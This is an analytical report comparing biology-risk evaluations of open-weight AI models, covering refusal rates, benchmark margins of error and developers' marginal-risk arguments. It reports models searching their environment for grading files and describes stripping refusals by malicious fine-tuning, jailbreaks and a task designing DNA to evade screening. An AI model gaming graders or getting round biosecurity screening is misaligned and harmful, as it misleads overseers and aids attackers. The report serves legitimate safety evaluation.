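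GLM-5.2 scored 5.9 points higher than K3 in virology. Because both models answered the same questions, the margin of error on this gap is smaller than their separate margins suggest. But if their results differed on one question in five, it would still be about 8 points, so the test does not establish that GLM-5.2 knows more virology than K3.

The leaders' scores are even closer on the human pathogen test. Beam scored 61 per cent, GLM-5.2 60.7 per cent, and K3, V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max 60 per cent each. The test has 100 questions, so first and fifth place differ by one question. On World-Class Biology, K3 led Beam by 10 points, but each score has a margin of error of about 10 points or more. That test's 96 questions cover only 46 scenarios, and an error about one scenario may cause a model to miss several related questions.

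Some differences between models are large enough to trust. In molecular biology, K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max scored about 59 per cent and the weakest model scored 43.2 per cent, a gap much larger than chance would explain. Reflection also ran a chemistry test of 408 questions from WMDP. GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2 and K3 scored between 77 and 78.2 per cent and Beam scored 62.4 per cent, with margins of error of only 4 or 5 points. However, the test had an unusual format. Reflection recorded which of four answer letters each model rated most probable, without letting it reason first, so the ranking may change when models can work through a problem.

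In two of the tests, all 13 models also scored above the human expert reference by more than the margin of error. On human pathogens, the weakest model scored 48.3 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the experts, and the margin of error was about 10 points. In molecular biology, the weakest model was 10 points above the reference, and the margin of error was about 7.

### The jurors were also contestants

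Free-form answers, unlike exact-match ones, need judgement to mark. For World-Class Biology, Reflection used a jury of three AI models (Kimi K2.6, gpt-oss-120b and a compressed version of GLM-5.2) and counted an answer as correct if at least two approved it. All three were also among the 13 models compared.

A juror may favour answers written in its own style or accept a mistake it would have made itself. Reflection reduced this risk by giving the jurors a reference explanation and a marking guide that the contestants could not see, and by requiring a majority to pass an answer. K3 might have gained from having its predecessor on the jury, but it also led in molecular biology, where there was no jury, so favouritism alone is unlikely to explain its lead on World-Class Biology. A check by human biologists on a sample of the answers would be more convincing.

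Reflection also had an interest in the results. It was judging how much risk Beam would add to what other open models already offered, so high scores for those models made Beam look less significant. But it also reported that Beam had the highest score on the test most closely related to weapons, which is awkward for its argument that Beam adds little risk. The exact-match results leave less room for bias than the jury's marks, and other evaluators with access to the tests can repeat the exact-match results.

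### Two DNA-design tasks

Reflection also tested the models as agents, using two tasks from SecureBio's ABC-Bench. According to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, the benchmark tests models' ability to carry out practical steps in assembling viral DNA rather than their knowledge. On tasks with well-documented procedures, leading models consistently matched or outperformed biologists with doctorates and at least two years of coding experience.

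In one of Reflection's tasks, an agent had to design DNA fragments that could be joined into a target sequence. GLM-5.2, V4.1 Flash and Inkling 1T succeeded in every attempt. Beam succeeded in 23 of 28 completed attempts (82.1 per cent) and ranked eleventh. Eleven of the 13 models solved every target at least once in three tries.

In the other task, an agent had to design DNA sequences that local screening software would miss. DNA suppliers use such screening to detect dangerous orders. The jury scored each attempt between zero and one, and K3 had the highest average, 46.2 per cent, compared with 27.9 per cent for Beam. When Reflection counted only the best of three attempts for each target, Beam's score rose to 51.6 per cent. An average can therefore understate what a persistent user would get, if the user can recognise the best attempt.

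Each task had only ten target sequences, so the margin of error on Beam's 82.1 per cent is between 14 and 24 points, depending on how strongly attempts at the same target succeed or fail together. Several models speculated about how the software would grade them, and a few searched their working environment for grading files but found nothing that helped. Nobody ordered or made any DNA, so a high score does not show that a supplier would accept an order or that the fragments would work in a laboratory.

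Beam never refused the screening task, although it refused most of the high-risk requests in Reflection's separate refusal test. CAISI saw a similar pattern in cyber tests of GLM-5.2, which refused openly malicious requests but carried out long technical tasks. A refusal rate measured with single questions may therefore be a poor predictor of how a model behaves as an agent.

### Two sets of refusal results

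BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal test, has 542 prompts. Of these, 398 are high-risk requests that a model should refuse when they come from ordinary users. The most dangerous tier has 249 of them, and the tier reserved for verified researchers has 149. The other 144 prompts are harmless.

Reflection ran BioTIER on its 13 models, and SecureBio ran the same version on 52 open and closed models between April and July 2026. *BioTIER* reports ten runs per prompt, while Reflection did three. SecureBio's jury consisted of small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose grades all matched on about 96 per cent of answers. Both juries counted an answer as a refusal if it gave only general background instead of what the user requested, and counted a substantive answer as compliance even if it came with warnings.

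The table shows the share of the 398 high-risk requests that selected models refused.

| Model | SecureBio | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 96.4% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 73.4% | Not tested |
| Muse Glimmer | Not tested | 77.1% |
| Beam | Not tested | 64.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.1% | 61.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.4% | 35.9% or lower |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Below 30% | 35.9% or lower |
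| Kimi K2.6 | Below 30% | 35.9% or lower |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | Not tested |

The two results for gpt-oss-120b differ by 14 points, or about 57 of the 398 requests. Both evaluators used the same questions, and OpenAI could not have changed copies of the model it had already released, so the difference must come from how the evaluators ran the model or judged its answers. GLM-5.2 scored at most 2.5 points higher in Reflection's test than in SecureBio's, so Reflection's jury was not simply more likely to record refusals for every model. One possible cause is that gpt-oss-120b was part of the jury that judged its own answers, though the evaluators may also have used different reasoning settings or handled empty answers differently.

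Given a gap this large, small differences between refusal rates measured by different evaluators are meaningless. The main finding about Chinese models still holds, because in both tests they were well behind gpt-oss-120b, and the leading closed models were far ahead of all the open ones that SecureBio tested.

SecureBio found that the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous requests. That finding is probably out of date since the release of Muse Glimmer. Even if SecureBio's method lowered Muse Glimmer's score by as much as it lowered gpt-oss-120b's, the model would refuse about 63 per cent of the requests, not far below some of OpenAI's closed models. An open-weight model can therefore have fairly strong refusals as published.

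Some American and French models had low refusal rates too. Nemotron 3 Ultra, from the American company Nvidia, also refused no more than 35.9 per cent in Reflection's test. In SecureBio's test, three models from the French company Mistral refused only 9 to 10 per cent, far less than GLM-5.2. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1 per cent, less than half the rate of the company's larger models.

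Most models answered nearly all of the harmless prompts. Beam answered 97.2 per cent of them, and the other 12 models in Reflection's comparison answered between 97.7 and 100 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model with the highest refusal rate in SecureBio's test, answered only 76.3 per cent. Most of the harmless prompts it refused were close to dangerous topics. Strong refusals therefore hinder biologists, but mainly in areas where safe and dangerous requests are hard to tell apart.

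### What a new permissive model adds

SecureBio also asked how much an attacker could gain by trying several models. It counted a request as refused only if a model declined it in at least seven of ten runs. By that measure, DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 high-risk requests. Six models together answered 388, and all 52 models refused the remaining ten.

This result matters for marginal risk because an older open model already attempts nearly all of the questions, so a new model that refuses very little can add few answers. Its answers can be better, however. K3 may correctly answer a question that DeepSeek-V3.1 answers badly, but both answers count the same in BioTIER.

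SecureBio also found one dangerous topic, which it did not name, on which safeguards failed in almost every model. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt about it. The four models with the highest refusal rates were all versions of Claude, and this topic accounted for 42 to 45 per cent of the requests they wrongly answered. An overall refusal rate can hide a gap like this, which would matter to someone interested in that topic.

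Refusal rates for hosted models can also become outdated within weeks. When SecureBio repeated the test in July, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5 per cent of the high-risk requests, up from 45.5 per cent, while GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent. Much of Gemini's improvement came from blocking by Google's service. A copy of GLM-5.2 on a private server changes only when its owner changes it, so until then earlier test results remain valid and any weaknesses remain in place.

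BioTIER does not cover jailbreaks, long conversations or languages other than English. The results therefore do not show how Chinese models respond to dangerous questions in Chinese, which may be the language their developers tested most thoroughly.

### When every model passes

In a recorded talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher said that models had surpassed human experts on many biology evaluations in the previous two years and that many of the tests were "pretty much saturated". A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between models. SecureBio runs a public dashboard of biology scores covering more than three years and nine companies, partly to detect saturation.

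Reflection's fragment-design task is close to saturation, since 11 of 13 models solved every target at least once. The four knowledge tests are not close to saturation, with top scores between 48 and 61 per cent. But the expert references are no longer useful as thresholds. All 13 models exceed the human pathogen reference, so a rule that treats that score as a warning sign would flag all of them and would not help a government decide which release to examine first.

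Easy questions add little to CAISI's capability ratings. In the formula behind those ratings, the information that a question provides about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. A question that the model has an even chance of answering correctly gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One that it answers correctly 95 per cent of the time gives 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05, so an evaluator needs about five such questions to learn as much. Questions that nearly every model gets wrong are equally uninformative.

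In the RAND report *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the same family of statistical methods to biology tests. They found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, but a set of harder tasks still separates the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers thought relevant to real-world risk.

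Their finding means that a small increase in an average score can reflect a large improvement on the questions that separate models. Suppose a test has 100 questions, of which all models can answer 50 and none can yet answer 30, leaving 20 that separate one model from another. If a new model answers 15 of those 20 correctly and its predecessor answered five, the total rises from 55 to 65 per cent. That increase is about the same size as the margin of error for a single score, so a reader could easily dismiss it, even though the new model answered three times as many of the 20 questions correctly. Publishing results question by question, or at least by level of difficulty, would show such changes without revealing the questions.

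Harder questions would improve the rankings of knowledge, but they would not settle how much a model helps an attacker. SecureBio, which wrote the tests, says in its *2025 in Review* that it is an open question how performance on them translates into changes in real-world risk. K3, for example, scored well above the expert references on all four knowledge tests, yet eight of the ten novices who used it in Reflection's trial scored zero on a written plan.

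### RAND's finding that open models are comparable

Reflection compared open models only with each other, but Steph Guerra's team at RAND found the open models it tested comparable to the leading closed ones. If this is true for biology, a government cannot assume that testing American closed models will give it much warning before similar capabilities become freely available. However, Guerra's public account of the study does not include the models' names, the tasks or the scores, so readers cannot tell how close the two groups were or whether the team tested any Chinese models.

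A finding of parity could be a result of benchmark saturation. Two models that both answer nearly every question correctly will look comparable even if one is much better at harder work. RAND's own analysis of biology benchmarks shows that this is a practical concern. A claim of parity would be much stronger if it were based on the difficult tasks that, according to Ellison and colleagues, could still separate models.

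Refusals could also distort the comparison if RAND counted them as errors. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, it found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35 to 90 per cent of the questions in the molecular biology and human pathogen tests, but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered. Refusals are a smaller problem in Reflection's results, because open models refuse less. Beam had the second-highest refusal rate of the 13 models on World-Class Biology, at only 4.9 per cent. The other three tests counted refusals as errors, so they may slightly underestimate the models with the strongest safeguards.

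SecureBio estimates more specifically that closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones. *BioTIER* takes this figure from Epoch AI's general capability index, so, like CAISI's eight-month lag, it is not specific to biology. Measuring the gap in biology directly would require running the leading open and closed models on the same difficult biology tasks, with the closed models' filters switched off and refusals reported separately.

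Muse Glimmer's refusal rate was 77 per cent and V4 Pro's was less than 36 per cent, but this difference offers little protection against attackers who remove a model's safeguards, which RAND found to be cheap. Such attackers would choose a model for its knowledge and its ability to carry out tasks, and the five leading models scored within one percentage point of each other on the human pathogen test.

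## gpt-oss, Code World Model and Beam: Chinese models as the baseline for other releases

Reflection tested Chinese models because it wanted to release its own model, Beam. If Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 already gave the public as much help with biology as Beam would, the company could argue that releasing Beam added little risk. OpenAI had used a similar argument for gpt-oss in August 2025, and Meta used it for Code World Model, a programming model. All three American developers included Chinese models in their baseline, the set of existing models against which they judged their own. The argument works well for a single model that is no more capable than its rivals, but it doesn't limit how capable open models can become over a series of releases.

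### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach "High" biological capability, its label for models that give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance open models' dangerous biological capabilities.

For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made a private version of gpt-oss that was as capable in biology as they could manage. They used a method they call malicious fine-tuning, training the model to stop refusing and to perform better on biology tasks with a web browser. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The training cut refusals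 of unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the model kept its general scientific ability.

The researchers then ran four biology tests on the retrained model, on a non-refusing version of OpenAI's closed model o3, and on three Chinese open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Expert reference | Retrained gpt-oss against the experts | Against the Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
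| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | 20% | Above | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Practical knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 80% | Below | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | Below | Significantly better |

SecureBio ran four more tests, which were earlier versions of the knowledge tests that Reflection later used. The retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 percentage points higher than R1-0528 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might "contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to release the model.

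The study also includes biology results for R1-0528, which neither DeepSeek nor CAISI had published, though most of the individual scores appear only in charts.

### Two Chinese releases changed the comparison

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the baseline changed during the assessment. At first, OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. After Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, OpenAI added both to its comparison and found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. This supported its conclusion that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field.

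If OpenAI had finished before those two releases, the same version of gpt-oss would have looked like a clearer advance. SecureBio had completed its tests before the two newer models came out, so the evidence on them came only from OpenAI.

### The rivals did not get the same training

OpenAI retrained only its own model. It tested the three Chinese models as their developers had published them, using jailbreaks to get past refusals, and did not give them a browser in its own tests. SecureBio gave R1-0528 a browser, but OpenAI said the set-up introduced some uncertainty. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated what the rival models could do in the worst case.

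This unequal treatment probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, which makes OpenAI's conclusion about added risk more convincing. When the researchers compared the released gpt-oss with the Chinese models without browsing, another open model already scored as well or nearly as well on most tests. But they did not measure the worst case for the Chinese models, and a retrained Kimi K2 might have scored higher than any open model in OpenAI's results.

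OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with its own model o3, which it had already judged to be below High. In OpenAI's in-house tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored below o3 on everything except practical knowledge, where it was one point ahead.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release. METR (2025) noted that o3 had beaten the expert reference on three of four biology tests, all except the one on published protocols. That test therefore seemed especially important to whether a model counted as High. METR asked OpenAI for extra checks on that test, and OpenAI corrected an earlier version that had overstated models' scores.

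METR also asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them, so outsiders cannot tell how close the retrained gpt-oss came to them. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's public account, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

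### Meta compares Code World Model with Qwen3-Coder

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Code World Model with Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-120b and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick. Code World Model has 32 billion parameters, which makes it much smaller than the other three. Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion.

Meta used public tests, three SecureBio tests and two private tests that it developed with outside experts. For the private tests, the experts identified laboratory procedures relevant to biological weapons and replaced the dangerous organisms with similar but less harmful ones. The questions cover work such as growing an organism, increasing production and finding out why an experiment failed. The table shows some of the results.

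| Test | Code World Model | Qwen3-Coder | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens | 31.2% | 33.2% | 48.1% (gpt-oss) |
| Virology, text only | 23.8% | 25.7% | 40.7% (gpt-oss) |
| Molecular biology | 32.7% | 38.5% | 47.4% (gpt-oss) |
| WMDP biology | 78.1% | 83.2% | 86.4% (Llama 4 Maverick) |
| WMDP chemistry | 64.6% | 65.9% | 76.5% (Llama 4 Maverick) |
| Meta's private protocol test | 43.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% (Qwen3-Coder) |
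| BioLP-Bench (errors in protocols) | 17.7% | 12.5% | 25.0% (gpt-oss) |

Meta concluded that Code World Model performs at or below the level of similar open models, and that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of a biological or chemical catastrophe. On BioLP-Bench, however, Code World Model beat Qwen3-Coder by more than the margin of error and scored slightly higher than Llama 4 Maverick. The first conclusion holds for that test only because the baseline included gpt-oss.

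Unlike OpenAI, Meta did not retrain its model to look for the worst case, though it said it intended to explore such training in future evaluations. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This assumption is weak because a non-expert can download a copy that someone else has modified. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed appeared after its release.

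Even so, Meta's conclusion is probably right. The models refused few of the questions, so removing refusals would not have changed the scores much. Code World Model also scored 17 points below gpt-oss on human pathogens. An attacker willing to pay for extra training could start with gpt-oss instead, so Code World Model adds little to what attackers can already get.

### Reflection's "Limited" rating

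Reflection announced Beam on 5 October 2026. According to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*, the company wants to compete with cheaper Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Kimi. The same models served as its safety baseline. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reported that Reflection planned to publish the weights and its safety results later that month.

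Reflection judges its models under what it calls the Open Safety Framework. The *Beam Model Technical Report* defines a "Limited" rating by two conditions:

- The model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders.
- It does not materially expand the range of threats compared with similar open-weight models.

Reflection rated Beam as Limited for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. For biological weapons, it reasoned that Beam's test scores fell within the range of existing open models and that a trial with 20 participants showed no added help compared with Kimi K3. It also cited an outside evaluation, the practical obstacles to making a weapon and the wide availability of comparable models. It concluded that Beam's contribution to biological-weapons capability was "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline".

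Reflection's definition includes no minimum size for a material change. Beam's lead on human pathogens is far too small to matter, but without a minimum, readers can't tell whether a lead of 3 or 10 points would have changed the rating. A developer that sets the minimum after seeing the scores can always set it just above them.

The human trial was also too small to support much of the reasoning, so Reflection's case depends mainly on the test scores.

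### The argument in steps

The three developers used different tests, but their reasoning has a common core, which can be set out as follows:

1. A release should count as adding risk only if it makes possible harm that would not otherwise have happened.
2. Attackers can already download models that would help them about as much as the new one.
3. Nobody can withdraw those models.
4. The new release therefore adds little risk.
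5. Open weights have benefits that outweigh a small added risk, so the developer may release the model.

OpenAI relied on this argument less than the developers of the other two models did, because it also checked gpt-oss against its High level. Meta's framework has risk levels too, but in its report Meta based its conclusion about Code World Model's biological and chemical risks on comparisons with other models.

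Biology tests can support only the second premise, and only in part. They compare the models' answers, but attackers also need to be able to run the model. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas the full R1 needs powerful servers. Even if the two models gave equally good answers, more people could run gpt-oss, and it would be cheaper to retrain. Wallace and colleagues list ease of running and retraining among the factors their scores leave out.

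Beam raises the same problem, because its biology scores do not show whether its lower computing costs matter to an attacker. Those lower costs are one of its main selling points. Reflection advertises Beam as needing three to four times less computing power than many similar models, yet its biological assessment found no increase in the accessibility of harmful activity. Help Net Security advises treating the efficiency figure as a rough guide, because Reflection's formula leaves out several costs. Computing costs may also be a minor obstacle compared with laboratory work.

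### How unmodified models can mislead

Comparing models as published can make a new model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Suppose a new model scores 50 per cent on a biology test and an older one scores 52 per cent. An attacker retrains both, raising the new model's score to 70 per cent and the older one's to 60. The new model appears to add nothing when the published versions are compared, but its worst-case version is 10 points ahead. If the older model gained more from the training, comparing the published versions would overstate the danger of the new one.

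In OpenAI's results, the released gpt-oss scored zero on the long-answer test because it refused to respond, while the retrained version beat the expert reference of 20 per cent. A comparison of released models would have made gpt-oss look harmless on that test.

OpenAI retrained only its own model, which at least makes the likely direction of the error clear. Meta compared unmodified models throughout, and Reflection described no such retraining in its biological assessment. Readers of those two reports cannot tell whether retraining would have improved the new model or its rivals more. Retraining all the models in the same way would give the best comparison, but it is expensive, and Wallace and colleagues said they did not have the capacity to do it.

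### A baseline that rises with each release

A larger problem appears when many developers use the argument one after another. Suppose the best open model scores 50 per cent on a biology test, and every new release may exceed the previous best by 3 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

50 + (10 × 3) = 80

After ten releases, the best open model scores 80 per cent, 30 points more than before the first. Each developer could truthfully say that its own model added only 3 points, but nobody decided that the total increase was acceptable.

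Current tests could not reliably detect such small steps. On a 100-question test, the margin of error for the gap between two models can be about 9 points, and reducing it to 3 would then take about 850 questions. A rule that allowed any release without a statistically significant improvement would therefore let many real improvements through.

The baseline has risen substantially. Meta and Reflection both used SecureBio's tests, and the table shows the best score among each company's comparison models.

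| Test | Meta's comparison models | Reflection's comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens | 48.1% | 60.7% |
| Molecular biology | 47.4% | 59.3% |
| Virology, text only | 40.7% | 56.4% |

The increases are approximate because the companies used different settings and, for virology at least, different sets of questions, but their direction is clear. The weakest of Reflection's 13 models scored 48.3 per cent on human pathogens, about the same as the best model in Meta's baseline. A new model scoring 60 per cent would have been about 12 points above every model in Meta's comparison but unremarkable in Reflection's. Its usefulness to an attacker might be the same in both cases, but only Reflection's later comparison would support a claim that it adds nothing.

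Wallace and colleagues had already warned that a series of open releases could gradually push capabilities to High or beyond without any single large improvement. They advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

### A baseline that nobody judged safe

Comparing models measures the difference between them, not how dangerous they are. If existing open models can already give an attacker serious help, a new model that can give the same help will still pass the comparison. DeepSeek published no biological-weapons assessment before releasing R1, but OpenAI used R1-0528 as a reference point for gpt-oss. This did not show that releasing R1-0528 had been safe.

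A model can also become part of the baseline because it was earlier compared with models already in it. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three Chinese models, Meta then compared Code World Model with gpt-oss and Qwen3-Coder, and Reflection compared Beam with gpt-oss and eight newer Chinese models. The next developer can add Beam to the comparison. The check against High gives some independent support for including gpt-oss, but a model added only because it resembled earlier ones provides no new evidence that the general level is acceptable.

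Özcan and colleagues make a related criticism of OpenAI's decision, calling its approach "a moving target", tied to the company's internal frameworks and made without external oversight. METR and other outsiders did review the method, but none could block the release. They add that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Such releases can raise the baseline for everyone else, including developers that test carefully.

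### Why added risk is still the right question for one release

These objections do not refute the argument when it is applied to a single release. A developer deciding whether to publish a model should ask what publishing it would change. If an attacker can already download Kimi K3, withholding a model that is no more capable and no easier to use does not hinder that attacker, but it does deny the model to hospitals, universities and companies that want to run one on their own machines. The Chinese models in Reflection's comparison would have remained available if Beam had been withheld.

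If other companies keep releasing stronger open models, the baseline will rise even if Meta or Reflection holds back. The baseline argument also gives developers a reason to test their rivals' models, and some of the most useful published biology scores for Chinese models exist because Reflection wanted to make a case for Beam.

The strength of the argument depends on how the new model scores against existing ones. Code World Model did not have the best score on any test in the table, so its release did not change the measured baseline. A model that sets a new record raises the baseline for later releases, so its developer needs to show that the new level is itself acceptable, which a comparison with weaker models cannot do.

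### Fixed thresholds and frozen baselines

A threshold based on absolute capability does not change when a rival releases a model. Many developers already have similar thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 developers, none of them Chinese, including OpenAI and Meta. It lists capability thresholds as a common component, meaning levels at which an ability would pose a severe risk and require new protections.

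A threshold limits a developer only if the developer cannot quietly change it. In its review of the gpt-oss study, METR said that developers should ideally publish defined thresholds and not update them for each new model. It recognised that this is difficult when better tests appear, and suggested as a compromise that developers update their thresholds regularly but share them with the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them.

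Others have proposed stricter conditions for more capable open models. Özcan and colleagues want shared standards that set out whether a developer can safely release a model at each level of capability and what additional safeguards it would need. For some future models, they suggest giving the weights only to verified users for approved purposes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiered release, with decisions based on demonstrated safety and the context of the risk instead of ideology or precedent. Under that approach, a developer could not justify a release solely by pointing to a similar model that is already public.

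Fixed thresholds are hard to set in biology because it is hard to know at which score a model becomes dangerous. For example, a threshold at the expert reference on human pathogens would have blocked all 13 models in Reflection's comparison without evidence that they give novices substantial help. A threshold based on uplift would be more meaningful but would require larger human trials than developers usually run.

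With a frozen baseline, developers would not have to choose a danger point. They would compare every new model with the best open models available on a fixed date and agree on a total allowance above that level. In the invented example, where the best model starts at 50 per cent, an allowance of 10 points would set the limit at 60. The first three releases, at 53, 56 and 59 per cent, would pass, but the fourth, at 62, would fail even though it was only 3 points better than the third.

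Developers that follow the rule are at a disadvantage when others do not. If a company outside the agreement has already released a model that scores 65 per cent, blocking one that scores 62 per cent prevents little harm and gives up that model's benefits. A frozen baseline can therefore limit the general level of capability only if the developers of the strongest open models accept it. Chinese companies had built most of the strongest open models in Reflection's biology tests.

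## Testing in China: Shanghai AI Laboratory, GLM-5.3 and Hy4

Any shared limit on the capability of open models would need tests that Chinese developers take seriously, and some testing already happens in China. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, published biology scores for 18 models in July 2025, but its February 2026 update had no biology section. In August 2026, Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. In November, the technology company Tencent released the weights of its Hy4 model with biosafety results, and said the model's biological capability was well below the high-risk threshold. Tencent's release comes closer to a pre-release weapons assessment than the releases of DeepSeek R1 or GLM-5.2 did, but its claim about Hy4 depends on a threshold that the company set itself.

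### Biology scores for 18 models

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven kinds of risk, including biological and chemical weapons. The laboratory tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese open-weight models, two from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba's Qwen family. The other ten were four Llama models from Meta, one model from Mistral, and five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

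The laboratory sorts models into three zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine use with continuous monitoring. One in the yellow zone needs stronger protections and controlled deployment. If a model reaches the red zone, its developer should suspend development or deployment until the risk is under control. A "red line" marks an unacceptable outcome, and a "yellow line" is an early warning based on a specific scenario that could lead to one.

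The laboratory places a model by considering who might misuse it, what resources they would have, and what the model could do for them. In biology, it describes four kinds of attacker, from novices with basic equipment at home to groups with hundreds of researchers. These attackers might try to produce a known agent, make one more harmful, or design a new one.

The laboratory acknowledged that trials with human participants would measure the risk most directly. It instead used automated tests to set preliminary risk levels and decide which models need closer study. Two of the tests concern laboratory procedures. In BioLP-Bench, which Meta later used on Code World Model, a model must find a mistake planted in a protocol. In ProtocolQA, it reads about a problem with an experiment and chooses a remedy from a list. The table shows some of the scores.

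| Model | BioLP-Bench | ProtocolQA |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 38.4% | 79.0% |
| o4-mini (closed) | 45.1% | 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (closed) | 44.6% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning (closed) | 30.3% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 20.9% | 76.9% |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 21.6% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 18.9% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 11.4% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.9% | 19.4% |

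R1-0528 had the best ProtocolQA score of all 18 models and came within about two points of the experts. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 108 questions, which would give its score a margin of error of about 8 points, so its lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet could easily be due to chance. On BioLP-Bench, however, it found fewer than half as many errors as o4-mini, a gap far too large to be due to chance on a test with 800 cases.

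The format may account for some of this difference. ProtocolQA lists possible remedies, whereas on BioLP-Bench the model has to find the mistake unaided. A novice whose experiment has failed has no list of answers to choose from, so BioLP-Bench is probably closer to the help they would need. On BioLP-Bench, the best closed American models were well ahead of the Chinese ones in mid-2025. To count as an expert on that benchmark, a person needed only a bachelor's degree in a relevant field and some laboratory experience, so beating the experts is less impressive than it sounds.

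These scores were public two months before CAISI published its evaluation of R1-0528, which reported no biology result. The laboratory tested only this updated version, not the original R1 released in January 2025.

### A safety score that measures ignorance

The laboratory combined the two procedure tests into a "safety score", which is the average of a model's error rates. For R1-0528, the calculation is:

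(79.1 + 23.1) ÷ 2 ≈ 51 per cent

Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, made more mistakes and therefore scored about 86 per cent. The score's name is misleading, because a high score reflects a lack of knowledge and does not show whether the model refuses dangerous requests. For an open-weight model, though, such a score is more useful than a refusal rate.

The third capability test was the public WMDP biology set. R1-0528 scored 86.3 per cent and o4-mini 87.7 per cent, a gap within the margin of error. All 18 models beat the expert reference of 60.5 per cent, which came from only two specialists working without outside resources.

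A model can outscore specialists on a test of weapons-related knowledge and still be of little use for fixing an experiment. The small Qwen model scored above the expert reference on WMDP but got only 19.4 per cent on ProtocolQA, about what guessing would get if every question had five options, as the laboratory's published example does.

The laboratory also tested refusals, using 297 openly dangerous biology questions and 600 prompts about infectious diseases that were more elaborate. It ran a similar test of hazardous knowledge and refusals in chemistry.

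It concluded that no model had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. It said that firmer claims would require detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. This is an honest reading of proxy evidence, though it leaves the models unclassified. The conclusion also came too late for controlled deployment, the measure prescribed for the yellow zone, because people had already downloaded the open models.

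### The 2026 update has no biology section

In February 2026, the laboratory published version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an update with tests of 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese. The Chinese models included Moonshot's Kimi K2, Z.AI's GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M2.1 and an earlier Tencent model, but none from DeepSeek.

The update covers cyber attacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Biology and chemistry still appear in an overview of the risks, with the same descriptions as in 2025, but have no section of their own. The laboratory's published biology scores therefore end with models from mid-2025, before Kimi K2.

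Liu and colleagues give several reasons for the update, including more capable models and the growing use of open ones. By late 2025, open models accounted for about a third of usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Liu and colleagues also write that strong open models need risk assessment more than before. These reasons would also justify new biology tests, so they do not explain why the biology results were not updated.

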